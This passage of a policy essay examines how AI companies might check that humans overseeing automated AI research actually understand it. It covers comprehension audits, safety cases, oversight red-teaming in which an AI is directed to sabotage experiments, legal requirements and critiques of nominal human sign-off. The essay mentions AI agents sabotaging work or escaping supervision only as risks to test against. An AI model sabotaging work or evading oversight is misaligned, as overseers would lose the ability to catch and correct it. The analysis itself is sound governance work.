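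Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to measure their own oversight. Bodkin and colleagues describe two of the proposals. In *oversight red-teaming*, a company directs an AI to sabotage an experiment, for instance, and checks whether its normal oversight catches the sabotage. In an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, the company goes back over faults it has found and records how much human and automated review each one had received and how long it went unnoticed. These measurements come closest to showing whether oversight works, but Chan and colleagues don't say what result should make a company stop.

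The proposals differ most in what happens when something goes wrong:

| Method | What triggers it | Who decides | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit (proposed) | Random choice, importance or signs of neglect | Auditors, with appeal to a review board | Work and dependent releases stop until the team understands |
| OpenAI's safety case | Starting or continuing a reinforcement learning run | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The run doesn't go ahead |
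| OpenAI's alert rule | A priority alert | Staff on call, or nobody if they don't respond | The run pauses |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing in particular, since access is continuous | Evaluators judge, but the company acts | Possible criticism, with no automatic halt |
| Chan and colleagues' measurements | A planned test or a known fault | The company | Nothing automatic |

A company could combine these measures. A language model can write a very convincing safety case, so the company could require the people who sign one to defend it in a comprehension audit, which would show whether they understood it. Oversight red-teaming could supply some of the evidence for the safety case, and embedded evaluators could conduct the audit.

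### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't specify how well overseers must understand a system. Where a system identifies people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

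Article 14 barely applies to research inside an AI company. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, lending, education and policing, but not building better AI. Article 2 of the Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. An engineer could therefore approve an agent's rewrite of the training code without reading it and still not breach Article 14. The high-risk duties also don't apply to anyone yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

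The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and California has its own law on frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with both, covers models it has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. So the plan deals with agents that escape supervision, which is different from making sure that supervisors understand what the agents are doing.

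New York and Illinois have also passed laws on AI safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's law is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, formerly Senate Bill 315. Bodkin and colleagues cite both laws as reasons companies are adopting more formal safety procedures. But they know of no published scheme for checking frontier AI that allows further development only if there is evidence that the people responsible understand the AI.

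In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and promises to support state laws until those are in place. So far, the federal government has the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and, according to NDTV Profit, not legally enforceable. An external auditor could examine people's understanding if a company agreed, but the company could later change its mind.

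Lawmakers who wanted to go further would need better information. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends policies meant to work whether AI progress is fast or slow. It finds no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures, but they count differently. A law that required closer review once AI did half of a company's research would not work until companies measured that share the same way.

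Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a security problem, because the agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models. Someone who tampered with an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. Approval rules therefore need to cover changes to the agents themselves as well as changes the agents propose.

An article in The National Law Review suggests borrowing a rule from finance. Stockbroking firms must name the people who supervise their automated trading systems, and a firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. An AI company would likewise name a senior person to answer for each highly autonomous system. That person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so. The company would also need documented human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor.

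Other industries already require proof of competence. Nuclear plant operators need licences, and drug makers in the European Union must employ a qualified person who certifies each batch. But Bodkin and colleagues note that these rules cover systems that engineers understand well. A licensed operator can learn how a reactor will respond to a closed valve, but nobody can yet work out from a model's code how the model will behave.

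### When a required human makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that assign people to oversee algorithms, such as algorithms that help officials decide who gets bail. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies can make a bad algorithm look acceptable. An agency that should have to defend the algorithm can instead point to the official who has the final say.

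An AI company could use a human signature in the same way. Suppose critics object that the company lets AI agents design the safety tests for its next model, and the company replies that a senior researcher approves every test. If she approves forty a day and can't tell a good test from a bad one, her approval gives the company an answer to its critics but doesn't make the tests any better.

She may also take the blame if something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to a failure in an automated system can absorb the blame, even if she had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it. The engineer on the night shift would be in that position, because she could only comment on changes that took effect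 in ten minutes.

Comprehension audits address part of Elish's criticism. The team answers collectively, and the company may not discipline anyone or lower their performance rating for failing. An executive has to fix a serious failure, and the halt affects the whole project. OpenAI also puts responsibility high up by making the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case. The National Law Review's idea of a named supervisor is riskier. It works if the company names an executive who can stop the system and who decides how much time people have for review. If the company names the engineer who happens to be on duty, that engineer becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

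Green's criticism is harder to answer. Before an agency could use an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Planted faults and oversight red-teaming can supply that kind of evidence, because they show how often people and monitors catch real problems. A comprehension audit doesn't show this, since someone may understand a system well and still miss its faults, and a company could even cite a pass to defend its oversight.

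None of these checks works well if people only want to get past them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that the underlying problem is the companies' culture rather than specific rules or laws. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees and says that people determined to game a rule will succeed. That is a good reason to choose rules that are hard to satisfy without understanding the work. It is easier to sign off on code without reading it carefully than to explain unfamiliar code to an expert at short notice or find faults that somebody else has hidden.

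A rule closer to Green's remedy would apply before a company handed a stage of its research to agents. The company would have to publish how often its reviewers had caught planted faults at that stage, and an outside authority could refuse permission. For the senior researcher with forty safety tests a day, the company would first have to show that she could tell good tests from bad ones.
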